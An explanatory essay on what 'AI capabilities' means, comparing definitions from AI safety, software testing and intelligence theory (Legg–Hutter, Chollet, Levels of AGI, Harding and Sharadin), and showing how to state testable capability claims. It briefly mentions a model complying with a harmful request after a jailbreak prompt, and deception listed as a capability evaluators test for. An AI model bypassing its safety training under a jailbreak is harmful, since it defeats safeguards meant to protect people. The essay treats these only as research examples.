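# AI capabilities: what the term means and how to judge a claim about them

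## What people mean by AI capabilities

In AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, "capabilities" are what AI systems can do. LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the risks of advanced AI, has a reference entry called *AI Capabilities*, last edited in August 2021. The entry defines AI capabilities as the "growing abilities of AIs to act effectively in increasingly complex environments". It contrasts them with alignment, which means efforts to ensure that what AIs do effectively is also intended by their creators and beneficial to humanity.

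It makes more sense to treat the word "growing" in this definition as a fact about the field than as part of the concept. Taken literally, it would mean that a system loses its capabilities when it stops improving, but a pocket calculator can still multiply even though it does so no better than it did decades ago. AI capabilities are clearly growing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, reported that AI could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That figure, published in February 2026, is already out of date.

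To "act" is to change something, not just give an answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking program. The program may finish with a message that the flight is booked, but the tester should check the airline's database for a reservation.

"Effectively" implies a goal and somebody's standard for meeting it. The same guide describes a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy. This counted as a failure under the scoring rule, but Anthropic's engineers thought the customer had ended up better off than with the expected answer. The definition doesn't specify which standard to apply.

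The posts that LessWrong's users have filed under the entry give a fair idea of the range of "increasingly complex environments". Some concern EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about as much practice as a human needs. Others concern Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, and Diplomacy, in which Meta's program Cicero had to negotiate with the other players. An environment can also be complex for a machine without being difficult for a person. Bengio and colleagues note that a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an agent's entire task.

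### Definitions that add conditions and expectations

The LessWrong wording leaves out how well a system acts and under what circumstances. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues covers both, defining capabilities as the tasks or functions that a human or machine can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". Those last three words are a recent addition, absent from both the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

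They are an improvement because conditions change results a great deal. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which accuracy on mathematics problems fell significantly when the questions included irrelevant information. They also show a model doing much better on mathematics and science questions when it has more computing power to spend on each answer. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already pointed out that what a system can do also depends on the tools and resources available to it. The claim "This model can do mathematics" may therefore be true only if the model has a calculator and an hour of computing.

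The newer definition also doesn't mention an environment or actions, so it covers both answering an exam question and running a company's servers. It is better for judging a particular system, while LessWrong's definition makes it easier to see why people worry.

Software engineers use the word more narrowly. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, a 2023 workshop paper by Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, defines a capability as a fine-grained specification of the behaviour people expect from a machine-learning model. Its example is a program that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car. The program's overall accuracy may look excellent because the test photographs show sunny streets and no wheelchairs. So the engineers separately specify that the program should recognise people in wheelchairs, cope with extreme weather, and detect pedestrians of all ages. They then turn each expectation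 into test cases, for instance by collecting new pictures or altering sunny ones to look rainy.

In ordinary software, a single violation of the specification is a bug. Yang and colleagues expect a learned model to make occasional mistakes, so they measure how often it fails on the cases for each capability and look for systematic failures.

The researchers also checked whether such tests provide information that a general score lacks. They trained 100 versions of a language model to tell favourable from unfavourable product reviews. All 100 did about equally well on home and kitchen reviews, the kind they were trained on, but their accuracy differed on ten other kinds, such as film and television reviews. The researchers then scored each version on eight small capabilities, including handling negation ("not", "never") and comparison ("better", "worse"). Adding these scores significantly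 improved a statistical prediction of accuracy for five of the ten kinds of review. Adding scores on random subsets of the reviews did not bring a similar improvement. The result is modest, but the eight tests were generic ones taken from an earlier study.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives nearly the same definition, a "fine-grained aspect of desired task behavior", and engineers still work this way. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman describe developers of coding agents who run a broad benchmark, see the total rise or fall slightly, and cannot tell why. Mullen and Gunderman recommend checking directly whether the expected behaviours happen.

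The word "desired" marks the main difference from usage in AI safety. In testing, a capability is something people want a system to have. Safety researchers use the word just as readily for things nobody asked for. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, lists deception alongside mathematical and legal reasoning as a capability that evaluators may test for.

Many researchers never define the term. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), the field has no rigorous, agreed conception of it, and people tend to credit a model with a capability when it does well on tasks that supposedly require it. A workable definition, drawing on those above, is that a capability is what an AI system can reliably achieve, under stated conditions, when its behaviour is directed at achieving it. The last clause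 follows a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". For example, if a chatbot answers in English because its user wrote in English, that doesn't show that it can't answer in French.

This definition of capability does not cover usefulness. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), capability makes productivity possible but does not guarantee it. Bengio and colleagues mention a study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks with AI help, while believing that it made them more productive. The definition also leaves open whether the system is intelligent, a word with its own formal definitions.

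### One word, three uses

Even people who agree on a definition use "capabilities" to mean different things: a single ability, a system's overall level of ability, or the research that raises that level.

When "capability" means a single ability, it usually has a label in front of it, as in "a coding capability". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, lists many such capabilities. It defines "code execution" as the capability to write, run and debug code, and has separate entries for planning and for managing computer systems. Governments also single out particular kinds of ability. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, report that the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of national security concerns about their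 "cyber capabilities".

"More capable", by contrast, normally refers to an overall level, which summarizes many abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives each AI system one overall estimate and a separate estimate for each of eight abilities. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates, but the eight abilities ranked in much the same order across systems. Memory for facts, language and social cognition were near the top, while planning actions and reasoning about means and ends were near the bottom.

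If AI systems have similar strengths and weaknesses, ranking them on a single scale loses fairly little information. Ranking them against people loses much more, because the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 cautioned that AI systems' strengths and weaknesses differ significantly from those of people. "More capable than a junior programmer" is therefore much less clear than "more capable than last year's model". Even a new version that is better at most things may be worse at the one its buyer needs.

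AI companies also use "capabilities" to mean a kind of research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists "Capabilities" as one category of the company's research, covering work that aims to make AI systems generally better at any sort of task. This includes making language models more efficient and improving the algorithms by which they learn from reward. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. Its stance is part of a long dispute over whether safety-minded people should do this research at all. A company can spend heavily on capabilities in this sense without producing a more capable system.

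### Models, systems and agents

It also matters whether an ability belongs to a model or a system. A *model* is the trained network, a very large collection of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A *system* is one or more models plus the software around them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

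An *agent* is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a task. It relies on software called a scaffold or harness, which works in a loop. Suppose a user reports that a website lets people log in with an empty password. The harness passes the report to the model, together with a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to open a file, and the harness opens it and returns the contents. The model then outputs a change to the code, which the harness makes. Next, the model outputs a request to run the program's tests, and the harness returns the results. If a test fails, the loop repeats until the model produces a final message or time runs out. Without the harness, the model could only have suggested a fix. For this reason, Anthropic counts a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and the model working together.

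The *environment* is everything the agent observes and acts on. Here that includes the files, the command line and the tests. It may also include other programs and people, such as a colleague editing the same code.

A *task* is a single problem with a defined starting point and a criterion of success. Testers usually run an agent several times on each task because its behaviour varies from run to run. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of problem reports from popular open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its code change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. According to Anthropic, language models' scores on this benchmark rose from 40% to more than 80% in about a year.

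### A claim to test

These terms help in examining an everyday claim such as "this agent can repair software faults on its own". The claim does not specify which system it is about, which faults the agent can repair, what help it gets, how often it succeeds or what counts as repaired, so a good score on SWE-bench Verified would not be enough to establish it. The later sections settle these points in turn.

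"This agent" might mean a model alone or the model in a particular harness. Anthropic has found that harness design substantially affects performance on long programming jobs. In one project, its engineers divided the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator, which together built complete applications in sessions of several hours. The same model in a simpler harness is a different agent, so we can't assume it would produce the same results.

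The term "software faults" covers very different problems. The empty-password fault has a clear symptom that somebody has already described, while another fault might appear once a week under heavy traffic and be impossible for anyone to reproduce. Success on reported faults in popular Python projects is decent evidence about similar faults in similar projects, but weaker evidence about faults in a bank's forty-year-old payment software.

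Saying that an agent fixed a fault "on its own" leaves out the people involved. Someone noticed the fault, reported it, and perhaps wrote the tests the agent uses to check its change. Someone may also review the change before it goes live. The agent's tools, time and computing budget also help it, and a claim that omits them is hard for anyone else to check.

Saying that an AI system "can" do a task doesn't specify how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent repairs a given fault in 75% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The higher number is relevant to a programmer who can look at three proposed repairs and keep the one that works, but a company that lets the agent change its live website unsupervised should care about the lower one.

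The last word to define is "repair". Anthropic's guide describes an example much like the empty-password case, with tests to confirm that the site now rejects empty passwords, a check that the security log records the blocked attempt, and a separate assessment of code quality. An agent could pass the tests but fall short on the other two. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

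## How capability differs from intelligence

It is possible to establish that an agent repairs software faults without deciding whether it is intelligent. People still confuse the two questions, partly because the best-known definition of machine intelligence sounds like a definition of capability. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". LessWrong defines AI capabilities in nearly the same way, in terms of acting effectively in increasingly complex environments. A recent review, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), puts definitions of intelligence like Legg and Hutter's among the closest to a consensus.

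A capability can be a single skill, such as multiplying or playing chess, but intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense spans "a wide range" and covers everything an agent might face, including situations nobody prepared it for. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable chess player if the rules changed, whereas IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it.

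### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned their phrase into a formula. They imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward. Nobody explains the game to the agent, so it has to work out from the rewards what to do.

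The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent. Legg and Hutter treat it purely as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
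- V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, averaged over all the ways the interaction might go.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of description halves it.
- Σ is an instruction to add up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

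Suppose the coin game gives a reward of ½ for a correct guess on the first toss, ¼ on the second, and so on, so that the total can't exceed 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V is 0.5. K is low for a string of a trillion zeros because a very short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

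The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits those four numbers but continues with 58, which would be a strange prediction to make. They want agents that make sensible predictions to do better on average, so they give simple environments more weight.

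A toy case with three environments shows the effect of this. Their shortest descriptions are 3, 5 and 8 bits long. A specialist gets the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.019 |
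| Most complex | 8 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Total | | 0.160 | 0.125 | 0.096 |

The specialist scores higher than the generalist despite being useless in two of the three environments. The generalist would have to score more than 0.78 in every environment to overtake it. An agent that specialised in the most complex environment instead would score only 0.004 overall.

Deep Blue is in roughly that last position. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a crude program that only keeps a table of which action worked after each observation, because the crude program would earn some reward in almost every environment. They aren't sure how well people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score almost as well.

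In the toy case, the simplest environment has 78% of the weight. Real environments are far more complex than any of these three. If the shortest description of a company's computer network took a million bits, the network's weight would be 2^(−1,000,000), and an agent could save or wreck the network with no noticeable effect on its own score. This is a serious defect for safety researchers, who care much more about company networks, laboratories and governments than about coin games. Legg and Hutter are still right that a very high score would imply good performance in most simple environments and many fairly complex ones.

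Complexity also differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complicated environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It would be very hard to predict, but an agent needs no skill to succeed in it. So when somebody reports that AI systems now act effectively in more complex environments, readers can ask whether the complexity made the task harder.

### Who chooses the weights?

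Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every possible environment. Legg and Hutter accept this objection but say they have offered a definition, not a test. They compare it to randomness, which mathematicians can define exactly even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. A practical test could approximate the score by sampling environments.

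This is a good reply, and Legg later acted on it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), he and Joel Veness generated random programs on a simple theoretical computer, used them as environments, and tested several agents. The agents they expected to be more intelligent got higher scores. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) makes the measure even more practical by replacing the infinite sum with something that looks a lot like an ordinary benchmark, a finite list of tasks that each have a weight and a score between 0 and 1.

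A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's K assumes a particular "reference machine", a theoretical computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. But K is in the exponent of an environment's weight, so ten extra bits divide that weight by 1,024. If another machine gave the three environments in the toy case descriptions of 8, 5 and 3 bits instead of 3, 5 and 8, the generalist would still score 0.096, but the specialist would drop from 0.125 to 0.004.

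Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how much the score can depend on the choice of machine. He picked an arbitrary environment and constructed a machine on which the one-digit program "1" describes it. That environment has a weight of one half, and the combined weight of all the others can be made arbitrarily small. An agent's "universal" intelligence is then little more than half its score in the environment Hibbard picked.

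Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, made the problem look worse. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, they constructed an environment that seems normal as long as the agent obeys the rule. If the agent ever breaks it, the reward drops to zero permanently. When the measure uses a machine that gives this environment enough weight, an agent that follows the rule gets close to the highest possible score, even if the rule is to do nothing. They also showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, can score close to zero if the measure uses a machine chosen to work against it. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same machine. Leike and Hutter called the measure's scores entirely subjective, which is notable because Hutter helped invent the measure.

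The main reply is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already proposed allowing only simple reference machines, and they expected the choice among them to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness reported that theirs was the first and only machine they tried, which suggests that sensible results don't require a lucky choice of machine. But they acknowledge that this is only one machine, and no one has found a principled way to decide which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter considered requiring that a machine be easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but noted that someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

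The measure gives simpler environments more weight, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for it. Hibbard made the more telling objection that Occam's razor favours short programs as answers to a question, whereas the programs in this measure are the questions themselves, and longer ones are harder and arguably deserve more weight. He conceded that with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. He proposed limiting the size of the environments so that larger ones could be given more weight.

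Treating all environments equally doesn't work either. Hibbard proved that if every finite environment of a given size counts the same, and none ever returns to an earlier state, all agents get exactly the same score. Agents can't learn anything useful in this case because the past of such environments provides no information about their future. Any useful measure therefore depends on somebody's opinion about which environments matter. A capability claim does too, but a properly stated one names the environments, so readers can see whether they are the ones they care about.

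### Chollet's alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can give a system skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Judging a system's intelligence therefore requires knowing, besides its score, what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, how different the new tasks are from that experience, and how broad the range of tasks is.

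His simplest example is a program that plays a video game using a lookup table, which stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations. When the program meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and copies the move. Since a game can produce unlimited data, a program with a big enough table can master it. Adding entries makes the program play better, but it still handles unfamiliar situations in the same crude way.

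Chollet thought the game-playing systems of his day were uncomfortably close to this. OpenAI Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. The system handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

A similar worry arises in Legg and Hutter's framework. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proved that for any agent and any single environment without randomness, another agent can earn the same total reward by replaying the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes. So a perfect result on one fixed task can't show whether a system responded to the task or recited an answer.

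When a person plays excellent chess, we can infer that they learn well, since nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines. A chess program may contain only the results of its engineers' thinking, and he says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

A system can therefore be capable without being intelligent in his sense. Suppose that one repair agent has trained on a million faults in Python programs and fixes 75% of new ones, while another has seen 200 and fixes 40%. The first is more capable at repairing Python. Then their owner switches to a programming language unfamiliar to both and gives each agent fifty examples. If the second agent is soon fixing 35% of the faults and the first only 5%, Chollet would have good reason to call the second more intelligent, provided it had no hidden head start. A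 system can also be intelligent without yet being capable. On the day of the switch, the second agent may have been unable to repair anything in the new language. Legg and Hutter raise the same puzzle about children, who learn quickly but can't do much.

Like Chollet's definition, Legg and Hutter's favours fast learners, because the agent enters each environment without a manual and the reward it misses while learning counts against it. Unlike Chollet, they don't consider how the agent got its ability. They would give a gigantic lookup table a high score if it really did succeed across a wide range of environments, regardless of how it worked. They also reject definitions that make efficient use of resources part of intelligence. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, wouldn't be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The computer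 scientist Pei Wang, by contrast, defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

Chollet's argument about shortcuts is convincing, but his description of deep learning is out of date. In 2019 he wrote that the evidence suggested these systems generalize only locally, like a lookup table that finds near matches, though he allowed that future work might show otherwise. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists what AI systems have done since, including constructing a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. No developer could have supplied worked copies of a proof that didn't exist. Such a system may still have needed far more data than any mathematician reads in a lifetime, so it could be very capable on new problems but a rather inefficient learner.

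*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea comes down to that alone. Chollet proposed to measure this efficiency with ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that assume little beyond the knowledge people are thought to have from birth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle instead. The buyer of a repair agent would also struggle to work out its efficiency, because that requires knowing how many similar faults were in its training data, which outsiders can rarely find out.

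### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how well they perform compared with people and how wide a range of tasks they can perform. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The grade doesn't depend on how a system got its skills or on its inner processes, so a system can reach a high level without thinking like a person or understanding anything.

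"Levels of AGI" defines five levels of performance: Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one matches the top 10%, a Virtuoso one matches the top 1%, and a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so the protein-structure program AlphaFold can be superhuman at its one task without being close to general.

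This definition is much easier to apply than the other two. A tester could compare a repair agent with working programmers without using Kolmogorov complexity. But the general levels are only as clear as the answers to three questions from Genewein and colleagues: on what tasks, on what types of intelligence, and compared to which humans? Two testers with different lists of tasks could place the same system on different levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that performance-based definitions of AGI may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them.

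A single level also hides the unevenness that makes AI systems hard to rank against people. Genewein and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Morris and others, call this unevenness "jagged". They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because current models are already superhuman in many respects and mainly lack generality.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, build on the 2024 levels. They use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with Competent AGI. They use "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a system that would reliably outperform, on virtually any kind of task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The system would need perhaps a tenth of that time.

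They base this picture on the Legg–Hutter score but say they don't mean it literally. They also say the tasks might be restricted to those of current and future human interest, though the theory would then lose many of its guarantees. The theory also fits present-day AI awkwardly because the score suits learning algorithms. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method, not with the trained model, which is what customers buy and safety testers examine. In practice, then, although AGI and ASI have "intelligence" in their names, their working definitions describe very broad capability, based on what systems achieve on tasks people care about.

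### Money, tools, access and copies

The hypothetical experts in the definition of ASI are limited to the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues added this condition because people become more capable as their technology and education improve, so the human standard would otherwise keep changing. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer.

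The same thing happens with AI systems. If somebody gave the repair agent a billion dollars, it could hire a software company and get many more faults fixed, but few people would say it had become more intelligent. Its Legg–Hutter score wouldn't change either, because the score measures how the same decision rule performs across every environment, and a bank balance is part of the environment. Without the mathematics behind it, the informal definition could seem to count wealth as intelligence, because a billion dollars helps people achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

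If capability means what a system can reliably achieve under stated conditions, then it depends on the system's resources, because they are among those conditions. Access is the clearest example. An agent that is only allowed to read a website's code can suggest a repair, but the same agent, running the same model, can make the repair if it has permission to change the live site. Tools are a less clear example, because a calculator can count as part of the agent or part of its surroundings, depending on where the tester draws the system's boundary.

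Faster hardware can make an agent more capable even if every decision stays the same, but speed alone doesn't raise its score in Legg and Hutter's framework. The environment in that framework waits for each action, so two agents that choose the same actions get the same score even if one needs a second per action and the other a year. In practice, an agent that takes a year to notice that a website accepts empty passwords is not much use. If the extra computing leads to better decisions, the Legg–Hutter score can rise too. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* is close to the ordinary idea of capability in this respect, because it scores the algorithm and the hardware together.

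Copying an AI system has no good human equivalent. Genewein and colleagues point out that people can copy a system exactly, including its memory of everything it has experienced, and can start or stop copies as needed. A hundred copies of the repair agent can work through a hundred faults in the time one copy needs for one. Copies can also improve the chance of fixing a hard fault. If the agent fixes a particular fault in only 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65%.

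That benefit depends on having a way to identify the attempt that worked, such as a good set of tests, and on the attempts failing for different reasons. Identical copies tend to share the same weaknesses. If the agent fails because it lacks information about how a forty-year-old payment system stores dates, a thousand copies will probably lack it too. Extra copies therefore help a lot with tasks that split into parts or whose answers are easy to check, and much less with tasks that need an idea none of the copies produces.

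Falling costs make all of this more important. Genewein and colleagues give a deliberately cautious estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An ordinary person could do far more with AI by the end of that decade, even if nobody trained a better model. A safety test that runs one copy of a model on a small budget may therefore be a poor guide to what someone with a large budget could do with the same model.

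### Why safety researchers prefer "capability"

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) gives several good reasons for safety researchers to talk about capability instead of intelligence. Intelligence has no agreed definition, and the word may bring in assumptions from biology, which can make an argument circular. For instance, if "intelligent" already implies having animal-like drives, it will seem obvious that an intelligent machine would resist being switched off. Whether a system pursues harmful goals is also a separate question from how intelligent it is. Hoscilowicz therefore prefers to ask what a system can do under a stated test procedure.

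Another, simpler reason is that harm depends on what a system achieves. A program that breaks into hospital computers is dangerous whether it reasons its way in or looks up the method in an enormous table, so the hospital's defenders don't first need to settle Chollet's dispute with Legg and Hutter over what intelligence is.

Hoscilowicz goes a little too far in describing capability as "clearly observable". A tester observes only that a system succeeded or failed on particular occasions. The tester then infers that the system can repair faults in general, and the strength of that inference depends partly on how the system succeeded. Its successes are good evidence of how it will do next month if it learned a general method of finding faults, but hardly any evidence if it memorised the answers. Even a researcher who refuses to discuss anything like intelligence has to distinguish these cases.

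Describing an improvement as a gain in capability also doesn't show where it came from. Suppose a company reports that its repair agent now fixes twice as many faults as last year. The company may have trained a model that learns better, or it may have added a million examples, bought more computing or given the agent wider access. All of these raise capability, but their effects differ. The company can remove the access in an afternoon, and the examples may not help with other tasks, but a model that learns better may soon be good at things nobody has tested. In the earlier example, the agent that could repair nothing in the new language on the day of the switch would have looked harmless if tested then, but after fifty examples it could fix a third of the faults.

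## Stating a capability claim so that it can be tested

An agent that has memorised the repairs for 200 software faults may get the same score on those faults as one that has learned a general method. A good capability claim is worded so that a test can distinguish the two.

Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what it means to say that someone "can" do something. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply that work to AI. The last clause of the working definition of capability, "when its behaviour is directed at achieving it", is based on their account.

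Their main example is whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To test this, somebody has to choose the vases, decide what counts as a correct judgement, and set the background conditions, such as the lighting, how long Kevin gets with each vase and whether he may touch it. For a language model, the background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

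### Luck, bad lighting and memorised vases

The crudest way to test for an ability is to ask a model one question under one set of conditions, then conclude that it has the ability if it answers correctly and lacks it otherwise. Harding and Sharadin derive three requirements for any account of capability from this test's failings.

One requirement is reliability, since Kevin may judge a single vase correctly by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. It has some tiny chance of producing any answer a good model produces, including a working repair for a faulty login page, but nobody would say it can repair software. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) make the same point about people in *Agentive Modals*. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, says she can hit the bullseye on her next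 throw. She might hit it, but that possibility isn't enough to make her claim clearly true.

A single failure is weak evidence too. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls it an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause may be an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misread the answer.

"Reliably" can also mean two different things. In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert distinguishes control over what one is doing here and now, which rules out luck, from the ability to do it in varied circumstances. A repair agent might fix the login fault ten times out of ten on one website but never fix the same fault on a site built with different software. Anyone making a claim about the agent should therefore state how often it succeeds and over what range of faults.

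Harding and Sharadin also require a distinction between competence and performance, which they take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Kevin makes more mistakes when he is distracted or the room is dark, but he doesn't lose his ability to spot forgeries. A model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the user adds a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around its safety training, and it would be odd to say that the jailbreak taught the model how to do this. An agent can also be wrong about its own abilities. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which tested agents on exploiting security weaknesses, recorded dozens of cases in which an agent judged a step impossible and later achieved it.

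The remaining requirement is that coincidental success should not count. Kevin may have seen all the test vases before, with their labels, and remembered which were forgeries. Or he may be sorting them by how worn they look, which happens to give the right answers for this set. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model that scored well on deciding whether one statement follows from another. BERT relied largely on crude rules, such as answering yes when the two statements shared many words. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples for which those rules gave the wrong answer.

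Mandelkern describes a conflict between two natural ideas, that success proves ability and that ability requires control. Somebody who succeeds by a fluke does so without control. Control is the better guide for judging AI systems, because people use test results to predict what a system will do next.

### Why "there are conditions in which it succeeds" is too weak

Reliability and the competence distinction suggest a simple account in which a model can do something if it reliably does it under at least some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people who work on AI assume something like this. The account excludes UNIFORM, and it allows for Kevin's bad lighting because he would do well in a better room.

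The simple account doesn't exclude memorisation. A model that has memorised the answers to a 200-question test will get all 200 right every time, under ordinary conditions. Running the test again won't reveal the memorisation, because recall is very reliable. The tester should write new questions, but the simple account doesn't explain why the old results should count for less.

Harding and Sharadin fix this by adding a condition. On their "conditional analysis of model abilities", a model can do X if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across many queries: *if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at X, then the model succeeds at X*. Recalling a stored answer is not directed at solving the problem, so memorised successes do not count as evidence that the model can solve it.

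They use "trying" as shorthand for the italicised "if" clause, without claiming that models have intentions. They use the word only to mark which explanation of an output best predicts what the model would have done on a different input.

### Testing whether an output is an attempt

A tester can therefore count an output as an attempt at X if it changes when the tester changes something in the input that matters for X, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

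Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with a model that answers 57 to the question "What is 23 + 34?" They compare this with two cases in which the model also answers 57, one where the user has told it to output 57 whatever the question, and one where the user has asked for a random number between 50 and 60. Changing 23 to 24 changes the sum, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" doesn't.

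| What the user asks for | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" | Is it an attempt to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Always 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| A random number from 50 to 60 | Probably another number | Probably another number | No |

An attempt doesn't have to succeed. If the model answers 56 to the original question and 57 after the change, and rewording makes no difference, it is probably trying to add and getting it wrong. Failed attempts have to be included, because if only correct answers counted as attempts, every model would get a perfect score.

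A tester can check a rival explanation in the same way. If the model is just repeating the number in the instruction, changing that number should change the output, but replacing the word "output" with "say" should not.

The test has several weaknesses, most of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the tester has few irrelevant changes to make. It can also be unclear how much rewording rules out memorisation. The test measures only behaviour, so it can't distinguish between two processes that always produce the same outputs. For example, a program that stored the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers would pass a test of two-digit addition. Harding and Sharadin accept this result, saying that somebody who had memorised every Ming vase could fairly be called able to detect forgeries. On this point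 they are closer to Legg and Hutter, who would give a big enough lookup table a high score, than to Chollet.

Two runs of a code-writing agent on the same fault may produce different code that does the same thing. To check whether the agent's output "stays the same", the tester should compare what the repaired programs do rather than their text.

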